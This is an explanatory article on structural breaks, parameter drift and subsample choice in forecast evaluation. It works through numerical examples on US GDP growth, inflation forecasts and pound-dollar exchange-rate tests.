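# Structural breaks and the choice of subsamples in forecast evaluation

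## What is a structural break, and how are forecasts tested on a long series?

A structural break is a lasting change, at some date, in the parameters of the process that generates a data series. Econometricians study breaks because most forecasting models rest on the assumption that a relationship estimated on past data will continue to hold. That assumption is doubtful when the data span wars, depressions and changes of policy, and so is any verdict based on a model's average performance over the whole period. Econometricians therefore have to decide how to fit a model to a history that may not be uniform, and how to judge from that history whether the model forecasts well.

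MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.S. GDP Then?*, for example, gives annual US real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services produced, at constant prices, from 1790 to the present. The series covers both world wars, the depression of the 1930s and the COVID-19 pandemic. Official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis begin only in 1929, and the economic historians Louis Johnston and Samuel Williamson constructed the earlier ones. Williamson explains in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* that the figures before 1909 rest on benchmark years, most of them a decade apart. He and Johnston filled in the years between partly from related series and partly by assuming constant growth, and he advises against using the data for sophisticated time-series analysis. If growth appears to behave differently before 1909, the reason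 may be a change in how the figures were constructed rather than a change in the economy.

Growth is uneven even within the official part of the series. According to *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, output fell by 12.9 percent in 1932, rose by 18.9 percent in 1942 and fell by 11.6 percent in 1946. It fell by 2.1 percent in 2020 and rose by 6.2 percent in 2021. Growth from 1930 to 2025 averaged 3.3 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP) (line 1)*. The seventeen years from 1930 to 1946 make up less than a fifth of that record but account for about four fifths of the total squared deviation from the average.

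The usual measure of forecast accuracy also squares the errors, so a model's score over the whole record would mostly reflect how it did in the depression and the Second World War. Someone who wants to forecast next year's growth might exclude those years because the wartime economy ended long ago. But large disturbances do come back, as 2020 showed, and a good score on calm years is weak evidence about how a model will do in a crisis.

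### Breaks, drift, regimes and shocks

A simple forecasting regression looks like this:

yₜ₊₁ = βxₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here y is the outcome, such as output growth, and x is a predictor whose value the forecaster knows at time t, such as the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The coefficient β measures how much the outcome moves with the predictor, and ε is the error, the part of the outcome that the predictor does not account for. If β is 0.5 and the interest-rate gap is 2 percentage points, the forecast is growth of 1 percent. Practical models add a constant and more predictors, but they have the same problems.

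The econometrician Bruce Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, represents a **structural break** as a change in the coefficient β, which equals β₁ up to a break date and β₂ afterwards. If β drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the same 2-point gap that used to imply growth of 1 percent now implies 0.2 percent, and a forecaster who still uses the old coefficient will keep predicting 1 percent. A break may change every coefficient in a model or only some of them.

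The mean of a series can break too, which econometricians call a location shift. Suppose that growth this year equals a constant μ plus half of last year's growth plus an error. Growth then returns over time to a mean of μ/(1 − 0.5), so if μ falls from 2 to 1, the mean falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. The variance of the errors can also break. In quarterly US GDP data for 1960 to 2011, Hansen estimates an error variance of 14.8 before 1983 and 4.9 after it, a decline that economists call the Great Moderation. A break in the variance need not change the forecast, but it does change how wide a margin of uncertainty the forecaster should put around it.

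Under **parameter drift**, a coefficient changes gradually, with no single break date. *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2014) reviews a common version, in which the coefficient follows a random walk, βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is a small random step. If the yearly steps have a standard deviation of 0.02, the coefficient will typically move by about 0.1 over 25 years (0.02 times the square root of 25). Any date for splitting such a series is arbitrary, because the years just before it resemble the years just after.

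**A recurring regime** is a state of the economy that ends and later returns with the same coefficients. Giacomini and Rossi describe the Markov-switching model, in which an unobserved state moves between a few values with fixed probabilities. If a recession has a 50 percent chance of continuing into the next year, recessions last two years on average. Old data stay useful in this model, though they may not after a break, because the last recession, however distant, may be the best guide to the next one.

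**A temporary shock** is a very large ε with unchanged parameters. In the growth equation, where the coefficient on last year's growth is one half, a shock of −8 percentage points lowers growth by 8 points in the year it occurs, by 4 points the next year, then by 2 and by 1. The equation itself has not changed, so the model should be left as it is.

In the first year of a collapse, nobody can distinguish these cases using output figures alone, because one very low growth rate is consistent with all of them. Ruling some out takes several later observations or evidence from outside the series.

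### How to simulate a past forecast

To find out how well a model forecasts, an analyst could publish forecasts and wait. With annual data that would take decades. The usual practice, which the economist Michael McCracken calls commonplace, is to divide the existing series and simulate forecasts for the later part. For annual growth the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a split point, the date at which the evaluation sample begins, say 1950.
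2. Estimate the model's coefficients on data up to 1949 only.
3. Put the latest value of the predictor into the estimated equation and compute a forecast for 1950.
4. Subtract the forecast from actual growth in 1950 and square the difference.
5. Move on a year: add 1950 to the available data, estimate again, forecast 1951, and continue to the end of the series.

According to Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, the purpose of the simulation is to mimic what a forecaster would have done in real time. But statistical agencies revise GDP as new sources arrive and definitions change, so the figures an analyst downloads today may differ from those available at the time. A simulated 1950 forecast based on the current FRED series uses numbers that nobody had in 1950. Rossi therefore recommends real-time datasets, which preserve the figures as they stood at each date.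 Even with such a dataset, the analyst who picks the model and the split point usually knows what happened later.

Step 5 also leaves open whether the analyst keeps the old years as new ones come in. An expanding window (many papers call it recursive) keeps every past observation, so the estimation sample grows with each forecast. A rolling window has a fixed length, so the oldest year drops out whenever a new one enters. A third practice is to estimate the coefficients once, before the evaluation sample begins, and never update them.

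In a small example, the forecast for each year is the average of past growth rates, starting in 2015. Growth was 2.9 percent in 2015, 1.8 percent in 2016 and 2.5 percent in 2017. The rolling window is three years long, and the evaluation sample runs from 2018 to 2021.

| Year | Actual growth (%) | Rolling forecast | Squared error | Expanding forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.0 | 2.40 | 0.36 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
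| 2019 | 2.6 | 2.43 | 0.03 | 2.55 | 0.00 |
| 2020 | −2.1 | 2.70 | 23.04 | 2.56 | 21.72 |
| 2021 | 6.2 | 1.17 | 25.33 | 1.78 | 19.51 |
| Average | | | 12.19 | | 10.40 |

The averages in the last row are the mean squared forecast errors, or MSFEs. The rolling forecast does worse in 2021 because the collapse of 2020 makes up a third of its estimation sample, compared with a sixth of the expanding forecast's sample. Over 2018 and 2019, the two forecasts have nearly equal MSFEs of 0.19 and 0.18.

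An MSFE of 12 means little on its own, because some series are much harder to forecast than others. Analysts therefore compare a model with a benchmark, a simple forecast that the model has to beat. The usual benchmark is the historical mean for stock returns and the random walk, which always forecasts zero change, for exchange rates. If the expanding average in the table is the benchmark, the rolling average has a relative MSFE of 12.19/10.40, or 1.17, so its MSFE is 17 percent higher than the benchmark's.

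Four forecasts are too few to support much of a conclusion. To decide whether a gap in MSFE is more than luck, analysts use a statistical test, typically of the null hypothesis that the two forecasts are equally accurate. The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis. Suppose a computer generates 1,000 artificial histories in which the two forecasts are equally accurate. A test with an intended size of 5 percent should reject in about 50 of them. If it rejects in 120, its size is 12 percent, and an analyst using it would report nonexistent differences more than twice as often as intended. Power is how often a test rejects a false null hypothesis. If one forecast is better in another 1,000 histories and the test rejects in 600, its power is 60 percent.

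"Equally accurate" can mean that the models would forecast equally well if the analyst knew their true coefficients, or that they forecast equally well with coefficients estimated from the available data. The survey by Clark and McCracken (2011), *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, uses this distinction throughout. A predictor that truly matters can still make forecasts worse if the analyst has too few observations to estimate its coefficient well. An economist who wants to know whether interest rates help to predict growth at all will therefore care about the true coefficients, while a central bank that has to produce a forecast will care about the estimated ones.

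### Three choices called "splitting the sample"

When analysts say they split the sample, they may mean that they chose where the evaluation sample begins, which past observations to use for estimation, or which periods to report accuracy for separately. These decisions are easy to confuse because a single date, such as the end of a war, can be used for all three.

**Where the evaluation sample begins.** When the expanding average is applied to US growth rates from 1930 onwards and its forecasts are scored up to 1959, the MSFE is about 60 if the evaluation sample begins in 1940 and about 11 if it begins in 1950. The forecasts for the 1950s are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from including or excluding the 1940s. An early split point leaves few observations for the first estimates, while a late one leaves few forecasts to score, which lowers the power of a test. It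 also matters a great deal whether the analyst chose the date before or after seeing which one made the model look good.

The choice of which past observations to use in estimation changes the forecasts themselves. For 1967, an expanding window that reaches back to 1930 gives a growth forecast of 4.1 percent, and a twenty-year rolling window, which by then contains no year before 1947, gives 4.0 percent. Actual growth was 2.7 percent. The two forecasts are close only because the slump of the early 1930s and the wartime boom roughly cancel in the average. They might not cancel in the estimate of a regression coefficient. As Giacomini and Rossi explain, data from before a break can bias the estimates, but excluding those data leaves fewer observations and increases their variance.

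Reporting accuracy separately by period can reveal reversals that an average over a long evaluation sample hides. Rossi compares two monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the British pound and the US dollar, one from a random walk and the other from a model that uses the difference between British and American interest rates. Over the full evaluation sample, the random walk is slightly more accurate, with a mean squared forecast error of 0.0245 against 0.0249, but the interest-rate model forecast better in the mid-1980s before losing its advantage. Rossi also examines inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. These were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades, yet a standard test on the whole sample detects no bias (the p-values are about 0.8) because the errors offset each other.

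Reporting each period separately is therefore valuable, but each period contains fewer forecasts than the whole, so real differences are harder to detect. Among many periods, a worthless model will also probably look good in one. A change in accuracy does not prove that the coefficient β changed, since Rossi shows that accuracy can vary while β stays constant, for instance because the predictor becomes more volatile.

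Suppose an analyst drops the years 1942 to 1945 because wartime controls distorted the link between interest rates and growth. That is a reason to exclude those years from the estimation sample, but it does not justify starting the evaluation sample in 1950 or leaving out the forecast the model would have made for 1946.

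## Why do forecasting models fail after a break, and when do they not?

Leaving out wartime or other years makes sense only if the analyst has some idea of how they would make a forecast worse. Econometricians call it forecast failure when a model's errors become clearly larger than its past fit to the data would suggest. Breaks can cause forecast failure, but some do little harm, and a model can also fail when nothing in the economy has changed.

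### A shift in the mean

In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) argue that location shifts are the main cause of forecast failure. After such a shift, a model errs in the same direction every period, even though its user keeps giving it new data.

Take the earlier growth equation, in which a fall in the constant from 2 to 1 lowers mean growth from 4 percent to 2 percent, and suppose that the forecaster goes on using the old constant. With random errors left out, the first three years look like this:

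| Year after the break | Actual growth (%) | Old equation | Error | "Same as last year" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.50 | −1.00 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.25 | −1.00 | 2.50 | −0.25 |

The old equation always forecasts a move halfway back to 4 percent, which is no longer the mean. Re-estimating it each year would correct the constant, but only slowly if the sample includes decades of data from before the break.

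A naive forecast that growth will be the same as last year misses the first year by just as much and then recovers. Clements and Hendry explain that the latest observation contains the effects of whatever has changed, including influences the forecaster doesn't know about. It also contains last year's random error, which makes the naive forecast noisy, and in this example its MSFE is 1.33 times the error variance. Once growth has settled at its new mean, the MSFE of the old equation is the error variance plus 1, the square of its constant error. If the error variance is 1, the naive forecast is more accurate, with an MSFE of 1.33 compared with 2 for the old equation. If the error variance is 4, the naive forecast's MSFE is 5.33 and the old equation's is 5, so a forecaster would do better to keep the old equation.

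A break in a slope coefficient can be much less harmful. Suppose mean growth stays the same, but the coefficient on last year's deviation from the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The old equation then forecasts too much growth after good years and too little after bad ones, and these errors average zero. With an error variance of 1, the MSFE rises only from 1 to about 1.16. Such breaks are also hard to detect, according to Clements and Hendry, but they can seriously mislead a government that uses the coefficient to predict a policy's effect.

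This reassuring result holds only if the predictor averages zero. In the earlier example, where the interest-rate gap stays at 2 points, the outdated coefficient makes every growth forecast 0.8 points too high, which is as bad for the forecaster as a location shift.

Forecasts often show long runs of errors in one direction, as the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts did from the 1970s onwards. But Rossi notes that unforecastable oil-price rises repeatedly hit the economy in the 1970s, so a run of errors may reflect bad luck. Clements and Hendry's algebra also assumes that the shift comes close to the date of the forecast and that the model already accounts for all earlier shifts. They acknowledge that gradual drift does not fit these assumptions well.

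### Policy changes and expectations

A relationship can break because people change their behaviour when policy changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) began from the old observation that prices and wages rise faster in booms than in slumps. He considered it a fallacy to infer from this, as some economists had, that permanently higher inflation would bring a permanent boom.

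A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose output rises above its normal level by half a percent for every percentage point of inflation that people did not expect. Inflation has varied around 2 percent for years, and everyone expects 2 percent. A regression on these data will give

output deviation = −1 + 0.5 × inflation

A government that trusts the regression might raise inflation to 6 percent permanently, hoping to keep output 2 percent above normal. But once people expect 6 percent, inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to normal. The regression's constant depends on what people expect, so it falls from −1 to −3. This location shift, caused by the policy itself, makes the old regression overpredict output by 2 percentage points every year.

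Slopes can change for the same reason. If 80 percent of any rise in inflation usually carries over into the next year, firms that set prices in advance will allow for 80 percent of it. If the central bank starts to reverse such rises quickly, and only 20 percent carries over, they will allow for 20 percent. In a passage that Rossi quotes, Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

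Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. It is most damaging to forecasts of what a new policy will do. While policy stays the same, the regression in the example forecasts well. Many economists responded to the critique by building structural models, which start from the decisions of households and firms and are meant to have parameters that do not change when policy does. These models have a poor forecasting record. Rossi reports that Edge and Gürkaynak found that, in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the models were less accurate than a simple mean. Rossi's study with Gürkaynak and Kısacıkoğlu found that the models forecast inflation less accurately than a simple regression of inflation on its own past values.

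### When success removes the correlation

The structural models' failure to beat a mean may not be evidence against them, because a good central bank makes the mean hard to beat. Rossi cites McLeay and Tenreyro (2019) for the point that policymakers who try to eliminate predictable movements in a variable may leave forecasters with nothing to predict.

Suppose that next year's inflation is

inflation = 2 + 0.5 × demand pressure − 0.5 × policy tightening + random error

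If the central bank never reacts to demand, a regression of inflation on demand pressure gives a coefficient of 0.5. If the bank tightens by one unit for every unit of demand pressure, the effects of demand and tightening cancel, so inflation is 2 percent plus noise and the coefficient is zero. If the bank offsets only four fifths of the pressure, the coefficient is 0.1. Demand has the same effect on inflation in all three cases. Adding policy to the regression does not help when the bank reacts one for one, because demand and tightening always move together and no regression can separate their effects.

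A forecaster who keeps the old coefficient of 0.5 will predict inflation of 3 percent when demand pressure is 2, although the best forecast is 2 percent. Demand still affects inflation, however, and the old correlation will come back if the bank can no longer react, perhaps because interest rates are already near zero.

Investors can have a similar effect in financial markets. Rossi describes Timmermann's argument that investors quickly adopt any successful method of predicting returns, and that their trading then removes the pattern the method relied on. She cites Sullivan, Timmermann and White in support, who found that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication.

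### Failure with no break at all

Another possible explanation is that the trading rules never worked. If a researcher tests 20 worthless and unrelated predictors at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64 percent. A predictor chosen this way will probably fail on new data, and the failure will look like a break.

Even without a search among predictors, a model can forecast worse than it fits the estimation sample because it has too many coefficients. Least squares chooses the coefficients that fit that sample best, so they fit some of its noise as well. With 40 observations, 10 coefficients and a true error variance of 1, the average squared error is about 0.75 within the estimation sample and about 1.25 on new observations with the same predictor values. The error rises by two thirds although the economy has not changed, and someone who compares the two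 figures without allowing for the number of coefficients could easily report a break.

Goyal and Welch, whose work Rossi reviews, studied forecasts of the equity premium, the return on shares in excess of a safe interest rate. They found that most models with a good past record, often due to the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did worse than the historical mean. The relationships may have broken, investors may have traded on them until they disappeared, or they may have been flukes, and it is hard to tell which. Data from outside the original search can help. For example, a relationship that investors traded away should still appear in years before the researcher's sample begins, whereas a fluke should not.

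### Accuracy and coefficients can change separately

Rossi argues that a change in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecast accuracy. Testing for such a change is the usual reaction when a model fails, but she considers it the wrong test for anyone who cares about forecasts. She supports this with four theoretical examples, two about a single forecast and two about comparing forecasts.

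Let the outcome equal β times last period's predictor plus an error, and let the forecaster ignore the predictor and always forecast zero. If the predictor averages zero, then

expected squared error = error variance + β² × variance of the predictor

| | Error variance | β | Standard deviation of predictor | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial situation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
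| Predictor becomes more volatile | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 |
| β doubles and predictor calms down | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.00 |

When the predictor becomes more volatile, the expected squared error rises by 60 percent with no change in β. When β then doubles while the predictor becomes less volatile, accuracy stays the same despite the break in the relationship.

Comparisons with a benchmark have the same problem. One of Rossi's examples compares a forecast of zero with a model that estimates β from a rolling window. Say the window is 20 years long, the predictor equals 1 every year, the error variance is 1 and β has been 0.5 throughout the window. If β drops to 0.3 in the next year, the zero forecast has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.3², or 1.09. The model's is 1 + 0.2² + 1/20, which is also 1.09. The 0.2 is the drop in β, and the 1/20 comes from estimating β on only 20 observations. The two forecasts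 are equally accurate, so comparing their errors in that year does not reveal the break. Rossi works out the path that β would have to follow for the two forecasts to be equally accurate in every period.

In her remaining example, β is constant and the forecaster knows it, while the competing forecast is the average outcome over the last 20 years. With β at 0.5 and both variances at 1, the model's expected squared error is lower by 0.31. If the predictor's standard deviation then doubles, the model's advantage rises at once to 1.06. Only the predictor's standard deviation has changed, but an analyst might conclude that the relationship has become stronger.

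The two halves of the argument are not equally strong. Accuracy can stay exactly constant while β changes only if other changes happen to cancel the effect. A change in accuracy while β stays constant requires no such coincidence, because the volatility of economic series often changes, as it did in the Great Moderation. That change in volatility may itself be a structural break, in the predictor or in the errors. Something in the economy therefore does change in these examples, but a test on β can miss it.

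Rossi advises testing forecast accuracy directly, period by period. She also reports Diebold's warning that forecast comparisons can have low power as tests of a particular feature of a model. A test on the full sample may therefore be a better way to find out whether β itself changed.

### Drift in a stable economy

Rossi notes that forecast errors can also become unstable when an analyst fits a linear equation to a nonlinear process. In *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025) argue that this may cause much apparent parameter drift.

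The idea is easiest to see in a single equation. Let y be the deviation of growth from its mean, and suppose

yₜ₊₁ = 0.5yₜ − 0.1yₜ² + εₜ₊₁

This is the same as

yₜ₊₁ = (0.5 − 0.1yₜ)yₜ + εₜ₊₁

An analyst who fits a linear equation with a changing coefficient will estimate the coefficient at 0.3 when growth is 2 points above its mean and 0.7 when growth is 2 points below. The coefficient seems to drift with the business cycle, although the original equation never changes.

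Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues prove a general version for models in which forward-looking households and firms respond to outside shocks. They assume that the shocks follow a stable process and that the model's equations are polynomials. Under these assumptions, the observed series follow a linear process whose coefficients vary over time if and only if the economy is nonlinear. When the equations contain squares or products of variables, regrouping the terms as in the example gives the time-varying coefficients.

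"Only if" is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem assumes stable shocks, which excludes structural breaks. If policy or the behaviour of the shocks changes, coefficients vary even in a linear economy. The theorem therefore proves that coefficients can drift without structural change, but an analyst cannot use it to determine whether a particular case of drift arose that way. It also deals poorly with abrupt limits, such as a floor under interest rates, and the drift it implies is negligible if the economy is nearly linear.

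The theory also implies that coefficients move together, because the same few shocks drive them all. To test this, Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues used quarterly US data from 1954 to mid-2013 on output growth, inflation, the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's policy rate), business loans and a credit spread (the extra interest that riskier companies pay). They fitted a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all five, and let its 70 parameters drift independently. They then looked for common factors in the estimated paths. Two or three factors were enough for the 55 regression coefficients, two for the 10 covariances and two for the 5 volatilities.

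The main coefficient factor has a correlation of about 0.98 with several measures of the financial sector's share of the economy. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because any two series that trend over sixty years tend to be highly correlated. The main volatility factor has a correlation of about 0.85 with a published index of macroeconomic uncertainty.

Another test compared the forecasts of a model with a few common factors against those of a standard time-varying-parameter model, in which every parameter drifts on its own. The test left out business loans and covered forecasts from 1980 to 2013. The table gives the square root of the MSFE for one-year-ahead forecasts that use either two or five past quarters of data as predictors. The factor model in the table is the version with separate factors for coefficients, covariances and volatilities.

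| | Standard, 2 quarters | Factor, 2 quarters | Standard, 5 quarters | Factor, 5 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Inflation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.49 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| Credit spread | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The factor model improves most clearly on the standard model for inflation with five quarters of data, where its error is 17 percent smaller one year ahead and 25 percent smaller two years ahead. For output growth, the factor model beats the standard model only when both use five quarters, and the standard model with two quarters is more accurate than either. The factor model's forecasts of the federal funds rate are mostly worse. Common factors seem to help mainly when a model has very many parameters to estimate. Both models have drifting coefficients, so the comparison does not show whether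 a model with fixed coefficients would have forecast better than either.

These results make it hard to infer structural change from drift in such models alone. Economists have often done so, for instance to argue that the Federal Reserve changed how it responds to inflation. Even when policy has changed, the coefficients may not reveal the change clearly. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues describe a simulation by Benati and Surico in which the central bank begins to respond more strongly to inflation and nothing else changes. Vector autoregressions estimated on data from before and after the change differed in every equation, not just the one for the interest rate.

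The cause of the drift also affects which old data are worth keeping. If a coefficient depends on the state of the economy, as in the equation with the squared term, old slumps remain informative about new ones, just as they do with recurring regimes. An analyst who blames the drift on a policy change in 1980 and cuts the sample there would discard most of the old slumps.

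## How much have forecasting relationships drifted, and how is drift told from noise?

Before attributing drift to a policy change, an analyst has to show that the relationship drifted. A common method is to plot the correlation between the predictor and the outcome over a rolling window of, say, 40 quarters. These plots often show large movements, but some are due to chance and others to changes in volatility that leave the coefficient β unchanged.

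### Why a rolling correlation wanders

Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 in every period. Statisticians usually work out the margin of error with Fisher's transformation of the estimated correlation r:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

With n independent, normally distributed observations, the Fisher z-transform of a sample correlation is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). A true correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a z of 0.31, and with 40 observations the standard deviation is 0.16. About 95 percent of estimates will have a z between −0.01 and 0.63, or a correlation between about 0 and 0.56. One window may therefore show no relationship and another a strong one even though the true correlation is the same in both.

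The difference between estimates from two windows contains the noise in both. If the correlation is 0.1 in one set of 40 quarters and 0.5 in the next 40, the difference just fails to be significant at the 5 percent level, though it would look large on a plot. Analysts also tend to notice the extremes. Among four separate 40-quarter windows with a true correlation of 0.3, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.45 and the lowest about 0.14.

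Rolling windows also overlap. Neighbouring 40-quarter windows share 39 quarters, so the estimate moves slowly, and chance alone can produce long, smooth swings that look like trends. If the observations are correlated over time, as most economic data are, the estimates will usually vary more than these figures suggest.

A correlation can also change for a reason that has nothing to do with chance or with β. In the simple regression from the first section,

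correlation = β × SD of predictor / √(β² × variance of predictor + error variance)

where SD is the standard deviation.

| | β | SD of predictor | Error variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial situation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Predictor becomes more volatile | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Error variance falls by two thirds | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| β halves and predictor becomes more volatile | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |

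Hansen estimates that the error variance of US growth fell by about two thirds in the Great Moderation. A predictor could therefore have become much more closely correlated with growth after 1983 even if its effect on growth stayed the same. In the last row, the correlation stays the same although the effect halves.

Plotting rolling estimates of β instead of the correlation removes the distortion from volatility but not the noise. In the initial situation, an estimate of β from 40 observations has a standard error of about 0.16, so 95 percent of the estimates will fall between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. Either plot needs a test that allows for how much the estimates would move by chance.

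### Testing accuracy in every window

A forecaster mainly wants to know whether the predictor improved forecasts, and when. Giacomini and Rossi proposed two tests for this in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010). Their fluctuation test works as follows:

1. For each date in the evaluation sample, subtract the model's squared forecast error from the benchmark's. This loss difference is positive if the model forecast better.
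2. Take the loss differences in the first window, for example the first 60 months, and compute their average.
3. Divide the average by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
4. Move the window forward by one month and repeat until the end of the sample.
5. Find the largest t-statistic, ignoring signs, and compare it with a critical value that allows for the search.

An ordinary t-test at the 5 percent level uses a critical value of 1.96. That is too low for the largest t-statistic from many windows, which will often exceed 1.96 by luck. *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2014) simulates critical values for a closely related test. They imply that the largest t-statistic has to exceed about 3.0 if each window covers three tenths of the evaluation sample, and about 3.4 if it covers one tenth. Shorter windows need a higher critical value because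 more of them fit in the sample without overlapping, and each adds another chance of a lucky result.

Suppose there are 200 monthly forecasts, the windows are 60 months long, and the loss differences have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation over time. If the model's average advantage in its best window is 0.3, the t-statistic is 0.3 × √60, or 2.3. That would look significant to someone who examined only this window, but it is below the threshold of 3.0. An advantage of 0.4 gives a t-statistic of 3.1, which is above the threshold.

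Now suppose the model is better by 0.5 on average for the first 100 months and worse by 0.5 for the last 100. The average over the whole sample is about zero, so a full-sample test will find no difference. A window in the first half has a typical t-statistic of about 3.5, which the fluctuation test would count as significant. (The calculation is 0.5 × √60 divided by 1.12, the standard deviation over the whole sample, which includes the switch.)

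The one-time reversal test is designed for a single abrupt switch like this one. The analyst splits the evaluation sample at a candidate date and tests whether the average loss difference is zero both before and after it. The analyst repeats this for every date from 15 to 85 percent of the way through the sample, and again compares the largest statistic with a critical value that allows for the search. The date with the largest statistic is an estimate of when the ranking switched. Rossi recommends this test for large, sudden reversals and the fluctuation test for small, continuous ones, but analysts rarely know in advance which to expect.

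A rejection by either test does not prove that anything changed. The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate at every date, so either test can also reject when a model beat the benchmark by the same margin throughout. To establish drift, an analyst has to test whether the difference in accuracy is constant, whatever its size. Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend doing this first, with standard tests for breaks in the mean of the loss differences. If these find no break, a full-sample test can establish whether one forecast is better on average.

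### Inflation forecasts and errors that cancel

Some forecasts have no obvious competitor, and the question is whether they could have been better. Economists call a forecast rational if its errors average zero and nobody could have predicted them from information available at the time. A standard test estimates

outcome − forecast = a + b × forecast + noise

and checks whether a and b are both zero. If a is 1 and b is 0, for example, the forecasts are 1 point too low on average, and adding 1 to each would improve them. The local version by Rossi and Sekhposyan repeats this test in rolling windows and compares the largest statistic with a critical value that allows for the search.

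Rossi and Sekhposyan tested the rationality of inflation forecasts from late 1968 to 2008 by the Federal Reserve's staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasts were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades. They pass the full-sample test because these errors cancel, but tests in rolling windows of 60 quarters reject rationality for both forecasters.

A third set of forecasts, from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey, fails even the full-sample test. Rossi and Sekhposyan attribute the different result to the period covered. The usable Blue Chip data begin in 1980, so they include many forecasts that were too high but none of the 1970s forecasts that were too low. The failure therefore does not show that Blue Chip's participants were worse forecasters, since similar forecasters can pass or fail a full-sample test depending on when their records begin.

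Each rejection carries the date of the last quarter in its 60-quarter window, so a rejection dated 1990 rests on forecasts going back to 1975. The clearest failures appear at the beginning and end of the 1990s and around 2005. When Rossi and Sekhposyan shortened the windows to 25 quarters, they also found strong evidence that forecasts in the 1970s were too low. The longer windows had mixed those errors with later ones in the other direction.

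A forecaster's advantage over others can drift too. The same researchers found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts contained information that the private surveys had missed, but this advantage weakened over time and had largely faded after 2003.

Careful forecasters could still have produced these results. If inflation occasionally moves to a new regime, a sensible forecaster will need time to tell the change from a temporary disturbance, and will make errors in one direction while learning. Rossi and Sekhposyan acknowledge that such forecasts may look irrational in hindsight even though nobody could have done better.

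The local test also loses power because each window contains fewer forecasts than the full sample. Rossi and Sekhposyan measured this loss in simulations with about 100 forecasts and windows of 60. The forecasting model omitted a constant from the process that generated the data, which biased the forecasts. In one design the constant kept the same value throughout, in another it appeared only after the first 45 or so forecasts, and in a third it changed sign at that point. The table shows the share of simulated histories in which each test detected a bias, with an error variance of 1.

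| Constant ignored by the model | Full-sample test | Local test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 55% | 36% |
| 1 throughout | 90% | 57% |
| 0, then 1 | 77% | 86% |
| 0, then 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5, then −0.5 | 3% | 15% |
| 1, then −1 | 0% | 19% |

The full-sample test is clearly better if the bias is constant, but it almost never detects a bias that changes sign. The local test still misses such a bias in at least four out of five histories. One reason is that every window of 60 in this design includes forecasts from before and after the change, so the errors partly cancel within the windows too. Passing the local test is therefore weak evidence that forecasts were rational throughout.

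### The pound, the dollar and the standard error

The pound-dollar forecasts from the first section seem a clear case of drift, since interest rates beat a random walk only in the mid-1980s. Rossi finds, using the fluctuation test, that the advantage in those years was statistically significant.

Martins and Perron dispute the evidence for this episode because of how the standard error in step 3 of the test was calculated. Loss differences are often correlated over time because calm and turbulent months come in clusters. An average of correlated observations is less precise than an average of independent ones, so the standard error needs a correction. Giacomini and Rossi assumed in their 2010 application that the loss differences were uncorrelated. Martins and Perron report that if the correlation is strong (a coefficient of 0.75 on the previous month's value), a test that corrects for too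 few months rejects a true null hypothesis about 70 percent of the time. Choosing the correction's length from the data lowers this to between 5 and 10 percent.

Unfortunately, the correction also makes real changes harder to find. In the example with 200 months, the loss differences are mostly positive in the first half and mostly negative in the second, which looks like correlation over time. If the correction reaches back ten months with declining weights, the typical t-statistic in the first half falls from 3.5 to 2.1, below the critical value of 3.0. A larger change hardly helps, because it raises the standard error along with the average:

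| Advantage in first half, reversed in second | t-statistic without correction | t-statistic with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

Martins and Perron found the same problem in simulations. When the ranking of two forecasts reversed a third of the way through the evaluation sample, the power of the corrected fluctuation test never exceeded about 90 percent with short windows and 37 percent with long ones, however large the reversal. The corrected one-time reversal test had power of at most about 60 percent. The power of a test for up to five breaks in the mean of the loss differences rose to nearly 100 percent as the change grew.

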